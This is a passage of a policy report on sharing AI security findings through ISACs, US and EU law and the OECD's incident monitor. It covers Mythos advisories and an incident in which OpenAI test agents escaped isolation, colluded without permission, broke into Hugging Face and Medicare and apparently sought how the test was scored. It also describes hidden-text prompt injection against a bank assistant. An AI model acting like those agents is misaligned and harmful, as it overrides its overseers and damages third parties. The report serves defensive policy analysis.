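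Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or those already sharing from sharing more. He also said the dispute had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy.

Daniel's evidence about the past year deserves more weight because he is describing what he has seen, while the business groups are predicting what might happen and want the law for their members. His evidence is a weaker guide to the effects of a long lapse, since the two lapses so far lasted only about six weeks and three days, respectively, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law each time.

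Both accounts fit the history of the law. Companies that have shared for years already have contracts, trusted contacts and their lawyers' approval. A company starting a new programme has to get that approval while the law is weeks from expiring. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), finds that short renewals make long-term planning difficult. AI companies are more likely than banks to face this difficulty, because many are still setting up their sharing arrangements. Experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily.

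#### Why the Senate has not renewed it

The law has support from both parties and from the Trump administration. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any long-term renewal to include an unrelated amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He gave "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" as an example of what the amendment would make illegal.

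Paul's complaint is partly about the agency CISA and its work on online disinformation under President Biden, whose administration denied that this work limited free speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same abbreviation. But Paul's position does not depend on that confusion. A bill that other senators badly want gives him a chance to pass an amendment he has sought for more than two years.

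The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, which it passed on 22 July, but the Senate's version does not include one. The extension's prospects should improve in 2027, when Democrats will control the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored an earlier ten-year extension, to lead the committee.

Congress has to decide whether to update the law or extend it as it is. Daniel suggests a medium-term extension of the current text, to give lawmakers time to write definitions for AI. This seems sensible, because a ten-year renewal without changes could leave it unclear until 2035 whether the law covers near misses and misbehaving agents, and waiting for perfect definitions would risk another lapse.

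### Meetings, regulators and compulsory reports

#### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 sharing law gives more protection to specific pieces of information, namely indicators and defensive measures, than to conversations. If hospital executives and officials meet to discuss how well the sector could cope with AI-enabled attacks, much of what they say will be neither.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies' meetings with the government a clear exemption from the rules on open meetings until the Department of Homeland Security closed it in March 2025. Its successor, ANCHOR-CI, needs an equally clear exemption to replace the protection companies lost. AI developers would benefit if ANCHOR-CI also included them, since they do not have a critical infrastructure sector of their own.

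#### The White House's request to regulators

In a memo on 7 December 2026, the White House told regulatory agencies to review their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing". The request covers sharing within industry as well as with government (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to act, and the memo is meant to ease companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). The companies include those in power, water, health and transport (The News International, 2026, *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing*).

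A regulator could promise in a memo not to penalise a company for what it voluntarily reports. That might persuade a bank to share if it fears its supervisor more than lawsuits from its customers. But only legislation can give companies immunity from private lawsuits, so the memo would replace only part of the 2015 sharing law if that law lapsed.

#### The delayed incident-reporting rule

Once CISA's final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered companies to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule, and the White House has been reviewing it since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

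CIRCIA will not replace voluntary sharing. The Congressional Research Service describes reports under CIRCIA as occasional and one-way, whereas companies and government can exchange indicators continuously and in every direction. A bank that sends FS-ISAC an indicator from a major attack on its AI assistant may still be legally required to report the attack to CISA. The hospital's near miss would probably not require a CIRCIA report, so other hospitals would hear about it only if someone chose to share it.

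### How the EU differs

In the EU, the NIS 2 Directive gives companies clearer permission to share near misses. Article 29 lists them among the information that companies may exchange voluntarily, along with vulnerabilities, attackers' methods and technical signs of an attack. The directive defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not, whether or not an attacker was involved. The hospital's case would fit this definition better than the American definition.

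Companies covered by the directive must tell the authorities when they join or leave a sharing arrangement. They can also voluntarily report incidents, threats and near misses, and under Article 30 doing so must not create new obligations for them. Separate rules apply to compulsory reports, including those on serious incidents under the EU's AI Act.

The directive offers less protection from legal claims. It does not generally bar lawsuits over sharing and has no exemption from competition law like the American one, although its preamble acknowledges that uncertainty about liability and competition law has inhibited sharing. European companies have to rely on ordinary law, national rules and carefully written ISAC agreements.

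European data protection law is stricter too. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even an attacker's internet address can be personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing it. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, which can provide that basis if the sharing is necessary and proportionate. A European bank has to justify every personal detail it shares, while an American bank has to remove those it knows are unrelated to the threat. When warning others about hidden text in an email, either bank could usually comply by sharing the text and the attacker's addresses but nothing about its customers.

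## What is done with shared findings, and does sharing help?

An ISAC's warning helps only if members act on it, for example by blocking an address, installing a patch, restricting an AI system or changing a contract. Members do most of this in private. Outsiders can read some of the advice, but they seldom learn how members responded and almost never learn whether the response stopped an attack.

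### What members do with a warning

#### Blocking and detection

Blocking is usually the quickest response. If FS-ISAC circulates the web address that received the first bank's data, a second bank can block that address and search its logs for earlier contact with it. The search may matter more, because it could show that the second bank has already lost data.

A detection rule can cover more than one address. For example, a bank could write a rule that raises an alarm whenever its AI assistant sends data to a site the assistant has never contacted. The rule would still work if the attacker changed addresses, but it would also raise false alarms when staff connected the assistant to a new service.

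In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), CISA officials described several obstacles that keep members from using every indicator they receive. Some organisations have little storage on their blocking devices, so they pick the indicators most likely to affect them. Some avoid feeds that are not sorted by sector. Many security products also lack support for the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, which makes shared indicators harder to use. CISA now scores each indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones.

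#### Patching

Health-ISAC's *Active Exploitations of an Authentication Bypass Vulnerability on Administrative FortiCloud SSO* (2026) is a typical patching alert about a flaw that let attackers take control of Fortinet network devices without logging in. Health-ISAC told hospitals on 28 January to patch immediately or switch off the affected sign-in service. The second option helps hospitals that can't install a patch during working hours.

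CISA had added the flaw to its public list of exploited vulnerabilities the day before. A hospital that patched on 29 January might have acted on either notice, or on one from Fortinet. Almost any result is hard to credit to an ISAC for the same reason.

#### Changing AI products and contracts

The hidden-text weakness in the bank's assistant may have no patch, so other banks would have to change how they run their own assistants. In addition to restricted permissions, FS-ISAC recommends limiting how many steps an AI agent may take and how long it may run. It also recommends keeping records that link each prompt to the model version, the tools the agent called and any human approval. A bank that received the warning could use those records to check whether hidden text had already misled its assistant. Banks should also keep testing, because a supplier may change the underlying model.

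A bank can also use a warning to press its suppliers. FS-ISAC's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Detection & Remediation Perspectives on Third Parties* lists 18 questions for them and describes signs of a strong or worrying answer. One question is how the supplier checks fixes written by an AI model. A strong answer would mention a test environment and a way to undo the change, while putting AI-written fixes straight into live systems is a red flag. FS-ISAC supplies the questions in a separate document so that suppliers do not see the guidance on answers.

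The advisory also covers contracts, mostly from the supplier's side. It tells service providers to expect tougher terms and to check that their contracts accurately describe what they can do. When a bank next renews a contract, it could require notice of a model change or repair of a critical flaw within days. Small suppliers may struggle to meet such terms, and FS-ISAC warns that some may pass the cost on to their customers.

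#### CISA's two AI exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency and decide who would do what. CISA held its first one on AI in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, participants included OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Palantir, and specialist AI security companies such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI.

The scenario had three modules and covered a multi-stage incident involving an AI-enabled system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, companies were to examine how they would respond, what they and the government needed to tell each other, and where their plans fell short. CISA published the scenario, and WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* drew water utilities' attention to it.

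The second exercise brought more than 90 experts to San Francisco, according to *Scale Hosts JCDC.AI Cyber TTX*, an account by the host, Scale AI. This time CISA tested a draft of its AI playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were introducing AI. Adding the operators was useful because they would report many of the attacks.

Participants in the first exercise concluded that an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In *Thoughts*, Lucas praised how CISA ran the event but found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. He suggested asking what information each party lacks, which would also show why it might want to take part. In the hidden-text case, the bank would want to know whether a newer model ignores the text, and the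 developer would want the email.

The exercises produced a practical result, the playbook. They are weaker evidence of how companies would behave in a real attack, because participants in a tabletop exercise haven't lost customers' data and don't need a lawyer to approve what they share.

### How ISACs responded to Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic held the model back from general release but gave about 50 companies and organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

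#### What members received

FS-ISAC's first advisory, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, was issued on 19 April. It advised firms to fix the flaws they already knew about before AI models found more. It recommended that they patch internet-facing systems first, then internal ones, and stop granting exceptions where a patch exists. The later update is stricter in several places.

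| Subject | April advisory | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair a flaw | Days, not weeks | Hours or days, depending on exposure and risk |
| Oldest acceptable software | Two major versions behind the latest | One major version behind |
| Inventory of systems | Own systems, their connections and third parties | AI providers as well |
| Use of AI for defence | Use whatever models are available | Use several types of model and avoid depending on one provider |
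| AI agents | General rules and human oversight | Detailed limits on permissions, actions and running time |

FS-ISAC's separate advisory on suppliers was more measured about the immediate danger. It cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, published on 13 April, in which Mythos carried out multi-stage attacks. The targets had weak defences and little monitoring, so FS-ISAC judged that poorly protected organisations faced most of the near-term risk. It found no clear evidence that AI could consistently carry out large attacks on well-defended organisations by itself. That assessment quickly became outdated, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face three months later.

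Health-ISAC published *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026) on 12 May, after joint research with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. The bulletin predicted that Chinese companies would match Claude Mythos within six to 12 months and that unregulated tools of this kind would spread by mid-to-late 2026. Its four key findings describe the threat and give no instructions. Health-ISAC's Denise Anderson was more practical, saying that hospitals would have to patch faster and plan how to take devices offline while they did so (quoted in Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*). Taking a device offline is harder for a hospital than for most companies, because a patient may be connected to it.

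These public documents give advice but don't disclose the flaws that Mythos found. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what Glasswing participants could tell outsiders. Anthropic said the participants had asked for this protection. It relaxed the terms in May, after Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, asked it to reconsider them, according to *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* in Becker's Hospital Review. A bank in the programme could then warn a bank outside it about a flaw in software they both used. FS-ISAC's update drew on the experience of members with access to the most advanced models, but the number of specific flaws members shared through ISACs isn't public.

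#### What members are known to have done

Luis Taveras, chief digital officer of the Philadelphia-based hospital system Jefferson Health, said it was arranging for staff to install patches the same day and using more AI to look for flaws. It was also working with vendors on weaknesses in their products, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. These steps fit Health-ISAC's advice, but Taveras did not attribute them to Health-ISAC.

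S&P Global reported that banks also tightened their defences and that regulators had discussed the model with bank executives. A bank that began patching faster in May may have been following FS-ISAC, responding to its supervisor or reacting to the news, and most large banks probably had all three reasons.

Many Glasswing participants went further, using Mythos to write patches and to check software before its release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Most ISAC members could not do this because they did not have the model. Anthropic also reported that the delays now came from confirming flaws, telling the software's makers and issuing repairs, rather than from finding the flaws. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed were still open in June, so even a bank that followed FS-ISAC's advice perfectly would often have had no patch to install.

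FS-ISAC may have created a way to measure its own influence. It asked firms to track how quickly they patch and to report the figure to their boards. If enough banks shared those figures with it in confidence, it could compare patching times before and after 19 April and check whether firms that opened the advisory improved more than firms that did not. The comparison would be imperfect, because firms that read advisories promptly are probably better run in other ways.

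### Does sharing reduce harm?

Research on ordinary cyber threats offers some evidence on whether sharing helps. Most studies measure how much information people share, how much of that information is new, or how useful recipients find it. These are easier to measure than prevented attacks.

#### The audits of CISA's indicator service

CISA's free service for exchanging threat indicators, Automated Indicator Sharing, dates from 2016. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reviewed it every two years under the 2015 sharing law to check whether CISA had the right procedures, protected personal data and got information to participants in time. The reviews did not compare breaches at organisations that used the service with breaches at those that didn't.

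The 2024 audit, which covered 2021 and 2022, found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and the number of indicators fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. CISA had stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organisation discovered it only through its own research. Auditors could not work out what the service cost because CISA had no detailed breakdown of the $31 million it spent on information sharing in 2021 or the $35 million it spent in 2022.

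The inspector general recommended a plan to recruit and keep participants, and better records of spending. The follow-up in September 2025 extended the figures to 2024:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The numbers of participants and indicators changed almost independently. Between 2020 and 2021, the service lost half its participants but only 18% of its indicators. Between 2023 and 2024, it gained 17 participants and nearly ten times as many indicators.

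A few large contributors account for most of the 93% fall. In 2022 one federal agency stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, and the collection reserved for federal agencies shrank from 9,484,158 indicators to 413,834, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Subtracting these figures from the yearly totals leaves about 404,000 indicators in the other collections in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022, so what companies could receive changed very little.

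The recovery is just as misleading. It came mainly from one platform, which joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform probably sent the same ones to both collections. If so, the yearly total counts them twice, because it adds the collections together.

Cost per indicator is also a poor measure, because one new contributor would make the service look ten times more efficient. CISA officials put the running cost at about $1 million a month. If the cost was the same in both years, each indicator cost about $11.40 in 2023 and $1.17 in 2024.

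An earlier inspector general audit covered 2019 and 2020, when participation and volume were both growing. It found that the information shared "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. For the 2025 review, auditors asked 135 participants for their views on the service, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. The participants the auditors interviewed called it useful, but people who value a service are more likely to answer questions about it.

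In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of infrastructure companies. It then stopped because it decided that the assumed successes of classified indicators did not justify their cost in technology and staff. The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had not measured those successes.

#### Why counting indicators does not measure benefit

The number of malicious web addresses an ISAC shares does not show how many attacks it prevents. Suppose one ISAC sends its members 1,000 addresses, but their security software already blocks 990 of them and attackers have abandoned the other ten. Sharing that list prevents no attacks. A second ISAC sends only one address, but an attacker uses it against 40 members the next morning, so the warning could help them block the attack.

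A better measure would be the harm that members avoided, but this requires estimating what would have happened without the warning. Comparing members with non-members is unreliable. Members tend to be larger, so criminals may target them more often. They may also have better security staff, who prevent more attacks and notice more of those that succeed. An ISAC's members could therefore report more breaches than other companies even if its warnings were excellent.

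#### How much do different sources overlap?

In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared indicators from two leading vendors of threat information with each other and with four large free feeds. They also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services.

Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* (2020) reports that two vendors' threat indicators barely overlapped. The larger vendor had 13% of the smaller vendor's indicators, and the smaller had 1.3% of the larger's. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to follow, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it an average of a month after the other.

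These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much each vendor misses. If the vendors found indicators independently and at random, the larger one would see about 13% of all indicators and the smaller one 1.3%. Together they would see about 14%:

1 − (0.87 × 0.987) ≈ 0.14

The assumption is doubtful. The true coverage will be higher if the vendors serve different industries or countries, because they will overlap less than they would by chance, and lower if both rely on the same well-known sources.

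Low overlap gives companies a reason to share, because each probably sees attacks that the others miss. But it doesn't show that combining the feeds would stop more attacks, since many of the extra indicators may be irrelevant to any one company. According to SANS's *The Value of Commercial Threat Intelligence Sources* (2020), the professionals who bought these services seemed to care more about saving analysts' time than about coverage. A short, well-chosen list from an ISAC may therefore be more useful to them than a huge feed.

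#### A community of 4,000 volunteers

In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group much closer to an ISAC. Its more than 4,000 volunteers collected internet domains that criminals used during the pandemic and published a free blocklist. The researchers asked whether so many people working together would find more threats, and whether free data would help defenders act.

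The coalition mostly gathered information that the security industry already had. Members submitted domains themselves, but an automated check kept many of them off the blocklist. The check relied on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses against many security products. It kept harmless sites off the list but also tended to reject threats that those products had not yet recognised.

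As a result, the blocklist lost its focus on the pandemic. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains were related to COVID-19, and much of the rest was ordinary phishing, for which other defences existed. The COVID-19 domains were more likely to be new. Existing systems had already identified 25.1% of them when the coalition added them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

In a list of 1,000 domains from the coalition, about 416 would be new to those systems. Between 14 and 36 of the 1,000 would concern COVID-19, and roughly 10 to 27 of these would be new. Domains related to COVID-19, the coalition's own subject, were the most likely to be new, but they made up only a small part of what it published.

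This study is the most encouraging because it shows that a community can find threats that established systems have missed. Finding a new malicious domain prevents an attack only if someone blocks the domain before a victim clicks a link to it.

An ISAC that handles AI findings could repeat the coalition's mistake if it accepted only reports that existing security tools can confirm. It would keep the phishing addresses and reject the hidden text. Someone who understands AI systems would need to check the unusual reports.

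#### What has changed since

All of these studies cover a period before attackers had capable AI agents. A one-month delay between two vendors was already bad in 2020, and it is much worse now that FS-ISAC advises its members to fix some flaws within hours.

Warnings may also be riskier than they used to be. FS-ISAC's supplier advisory explains that AI tools can help attackers turn a public patch or advisory into a working attack. An early warning helps members who act the same day, but those who wait a month may be worse off than if nobody had published it. Confidential sharing reduces this risk as long as the warning doesn't leak.

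CISA's service has used newer standards since 2022, and CISA planned to make it part of a broader platform that would also connect to commercial feeds. In 2025 the agency promised the inspector general a review of the service's costs and benefits by 30 June 2026. That review could be more informative than the audits if it traces some indicators to the attacks they blocked.

#### No study of AI findings

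No study appears to have measured whether sharing AI security findings reduces harm, and the closest evidence is indirect. The COVID-19 study suggests that specialised groups find new things, and the Mythos case shows that ISACs can send advice within weeks and revise it as members learn more.

An ISAC could run a useful, inexpensive study. Suppose FS-ISAC had a harmless test for the hidden-text weakness and 200 member banks agreed to take part. It could send them the test and the recommended settings, and ask them to run the test immediately and again a month later. If 120 banks' assistants failed the first time and 30 failed the second, 90 banks would have fixed the weakness.

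Some banks that fix a flaw after a warning would have fixed it anyway, perhaps because a supplier updated its model. To allow for this, FS-ISAC could send every bank the written warning and have an analyst also phone half of them, chosen at random. No bank would go unprotected, and comparing the share of banks in each group that fixed the flaw would show whether the call was worth an analyst's time.

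### How governments use the OECD's work

The OECD's work on incidents helps if it leads governments to write better rules or notice a problem sooner. The OECD does not expect its readers to use this work to block anything. Governments and researchers have made more visible use of its definitions than of its data.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines a "serious incident" in much the same way as the OECD defines an AI incident, but with a higher threshold for most kinds of harm. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes both definitions.

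| Kind of harm | OECD: AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights |
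| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

A higher threshold makes sense for a legal duty, since companies would otherwise have to report every minor fault. But it also excludes near misses and unexploited weaknesses, which the OECD counts as hazards.

Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office instead.

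The theft of customers' balances through the bank's assistant would probably not trigger Article 73, because drafting replies to emails is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. Deciding whether a person gets a loan is a high-risk use, so if hidden text made an AI system reject applicants from one ethnic group, its provider would probably have to report it.

When the Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, it said it was seeking to align with international work, including AIM and the common reporting framework. If national authorities collected similar details, the OECD could compare cases from several countries. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) describes the framework as non-binding, so the legal duty to report would still come from the AI Act.

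#### A proposal for telecoms in India

Agarwal, of India's Department of Telecommunications, and Nene, of a defence institute, reviewed India's telecoms, cybersecurity and data protection rules. They found that the rules covered hacks and data breaches but left out many other failures of AI systems. For example, an AI spam filter might block genuine calls and messages without anyone attacking it or stealing data.

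They based their definition of a telecoms AI incident partly on the OECD's and the EU's. It covers degraded service and the introduction of bias or unpredictable results, as well as harm to people and property. They consider the EU's threshold too high for telecoms, because a network can serve customers badly for months without suffering a "serious and irreversible disruption".

The researchers' eight recommendations include compulsory reports of high-risk AI failures, a standard form and one existing government body to manage the data. An Indian official helped write the paper, but its publication does not mean that India has adopted the proposals. The proposal is good evidence that the OECD's definition is useful to people drafting rules, but it is no evidence that AIM's data changed their minds. The researchers also argue that two other public collections, including the AI Incident Database,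 lack the detail that telecoms regulators need.

Their definition could also create a lot of work. Almost any AI system sometimes produces an unpredictable result, so a regulator that took the wording literally might receive thousands of trivial reports. Limiting the duty to high-risk failures would help, provided the rules explained which failures count as high-risk.

#### Citing the data and acting on it

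Researchers, including those at Stanford HAI, use the OECD's definitions and AIM's data, which saves them from collecting cases themselves. Officials who cite the same figures in a government report may only be using them to support a decision they had already made.

Better evidence would link the data to a particular decision. Suppose a bank regulator saw in AIM that AI assistants had leaked customers' data in four countries, and then added AI assistants to its next round of inspections. If the regulator cited those entries as the reason in its inspection plan, and had not mentioned AI assistants in the previous year's plan, the OECD could reasonably claim some credit. No government appears to have published an example this clear.

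Governments seem to respond more readily to their own incidents than to those in other countries. A health department breach led to Australia's planned AI regulator, and officials there did not need a database to know about it. AIM could be more useful to a country that has not yet had such a breach, if its officials look at Australia's before choosing which incidents companies must report.

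## Can one report serve both an ISAC and the OECD?

A company that wants to warn its sector and inform governments about the same event currently has to report it to each separately. No formal route appears to carry findings from ISACs to the OECD or back. AIM picks up an ISAC's warning only if the press covers it, and ISAC analysts read AIM as any member of the public would. Perset and colleagues report that the OECD works with the AI Incident Database on monitoring and reporting. Longpre and colleagues found that some governments, including the Dutch, use the OECD's form to share information internally. Neither arrangement appears to involve ISACs.

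An ISAC and the OECD each recorded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so the incident is a useful test of whether one report could serve both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were in Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, gained access to limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

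OpenAI let staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of those had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said on 21 July that the models were after the test's answers, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

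The facts came out over several weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicate and reach the internet without permission during training | One team at OpenAI |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a software flaw that its agents had exploited | JFrog, which makes the software |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | The public; Hugging Face also tells law enforcement |
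| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI names JFrog's product and says its models had used accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI contacts affected services directly |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' communication at a security conference | The conference audience, then the public |
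| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their full reports | The public |

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not realise that the agents were communicating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

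The two companies also took several days to discover that they were investigating the same event. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

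A private exchange of threat indicators might have shortened this delay. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 16 July and shared it with a group that included OpenAI, OpenAI could have recognised it immediately and might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contains no indicators, and neither it nor OpenAI's 21 July announcement mentions an ISAC.

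#### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

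Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after the attack ended, while Australia waited about three months. One difference is that Hugging Face had detected the intruder itself and gone public, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own records. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach throughout or discovered it later.

This delay would be easy to miss in an OECD report. The common reporting framework includes the date an incident first occurred, but none of its 29 criteria covers when the company discovered it or told the victim. A government that wants to know how quickly companies tell victims about incidents would have to add those two dates to its own version of the form.

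### The case as an ISAC alert and as an OECD report

OT-ISAC serves organisations that use operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power plants. It published *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement.

The table compares that alert with a report on the OECD's form. The OECD column uses labels from the OECD's first AIM entry on the break-in where they exist, and otherwise draws on what OpenAI and METR later published.

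| Field | ISAC alert | OECD report | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | OpenAI models escaped a test and entered part of Hugging Face's systems | The same | Both |
| Date | Test in early July; disclosures on 16 and 21 July | First known access to Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July | Both |
| AI system and developer | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model; OpenAI | The same | Both |
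| Source | Two company announcements and a LinkedIn article | The submitter's role and supporting material | Both |
| Harm | Exposure of some internal datasets and credentials | Economic or property harm; harm to reputation | Both, in different detail |
| Autonomy | Reported as autonomous, but not independently confirmed | High | Both |
| Permission to share | TLP clear | No field | Defenders |
| Who should act | Members that use Hugging Face, AI agents or their own AI infrastructure | No field | Defenders |
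| Urgency | Low for industrial operations, moderate for companies using AI | No field | Defenders |
| Signs to look for | No public indicators; a list of suspicious behaviour | No field | Defenders |
| Advice | Replace access tokens; limit agents' network access; keep them away from industrial systems | No field for advice, only for action already taken | Defenders |
| Severity | No OECD category | AI incident | Policymakers |
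| AI principles | None | Robustness and digital security; safety | Policymakers |
| Industry and business function | No OECD category | Digital security and IT hosting; information security | Policymakers |
| Link to the model | Not yet known | Training had rewarded some similar behaviour | Mainly policymakers and AI developers |
| Interaction of several AI systems | Not yet known | Yes, about 1,200 agents | Mainly policymakers and AI developers |

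The shared fields are mostly basic facts that a company could write once. The other fields depend on what the reader has to decide. OT-ISAC tells members that don't use Hugging Face, AI agents or AI infrastructure that they don't need to act, which is useful to an engineer but of little interest to a ministry. A ministry can use the OECD's industry labels to compare this case with others, but the labels don't help anyone secure a network.

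Even a shared field can mean different things to the two audiences. The explanation in AIM's entry classifies the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, while OT-ISAC found no confirmed targeting of critical infrastructure. Both descriptions are defensible because the OECD's form counts information technology as critical infrastructure and OT-ISAC focused mainly on industrial systems. But a power company that received only the OECD's label might start an unnecessary emergency review.

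Policymakers also need explanations that neither column provides. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would fix it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower investigation first to establish the basic facts. An ISAC cannot hold an alert until the full investigation is finished.

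One of Hugging Face's lessons would fit poorly in either report. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. Policymakers should also know that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but the OECD's form has no field for problems during the response, and OT-ISAC did not include the lesson in its alert.

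#### What connected the two channels

Publishing the information achieved most of what a formal link would have. OT-ISAC based its alert on the companies' announcements, and AIM used press coverage of the same events. Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, also cited the companies' posts in an advisory on how to defend against similar attacks. If OpenAI had told only a confidential group, none of these bodies could have used the information unless that group passed it on.

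The OECD would still benefit from a first-hand report. The OECD's software added at least two entries in August to the five from July. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) covers the agents' communication. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), dated 27 August, attributes the incident to a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI's technical report, published the day before, attributes the attack to the cybersecurity test and mainly to an internal research model. Someone who relied on the Codex entry could propose rules for the wrong product.

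### One form for several recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues developed, comes closest to a single report that serves both an ISAC and the OECD. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but users can fill in up to 30.

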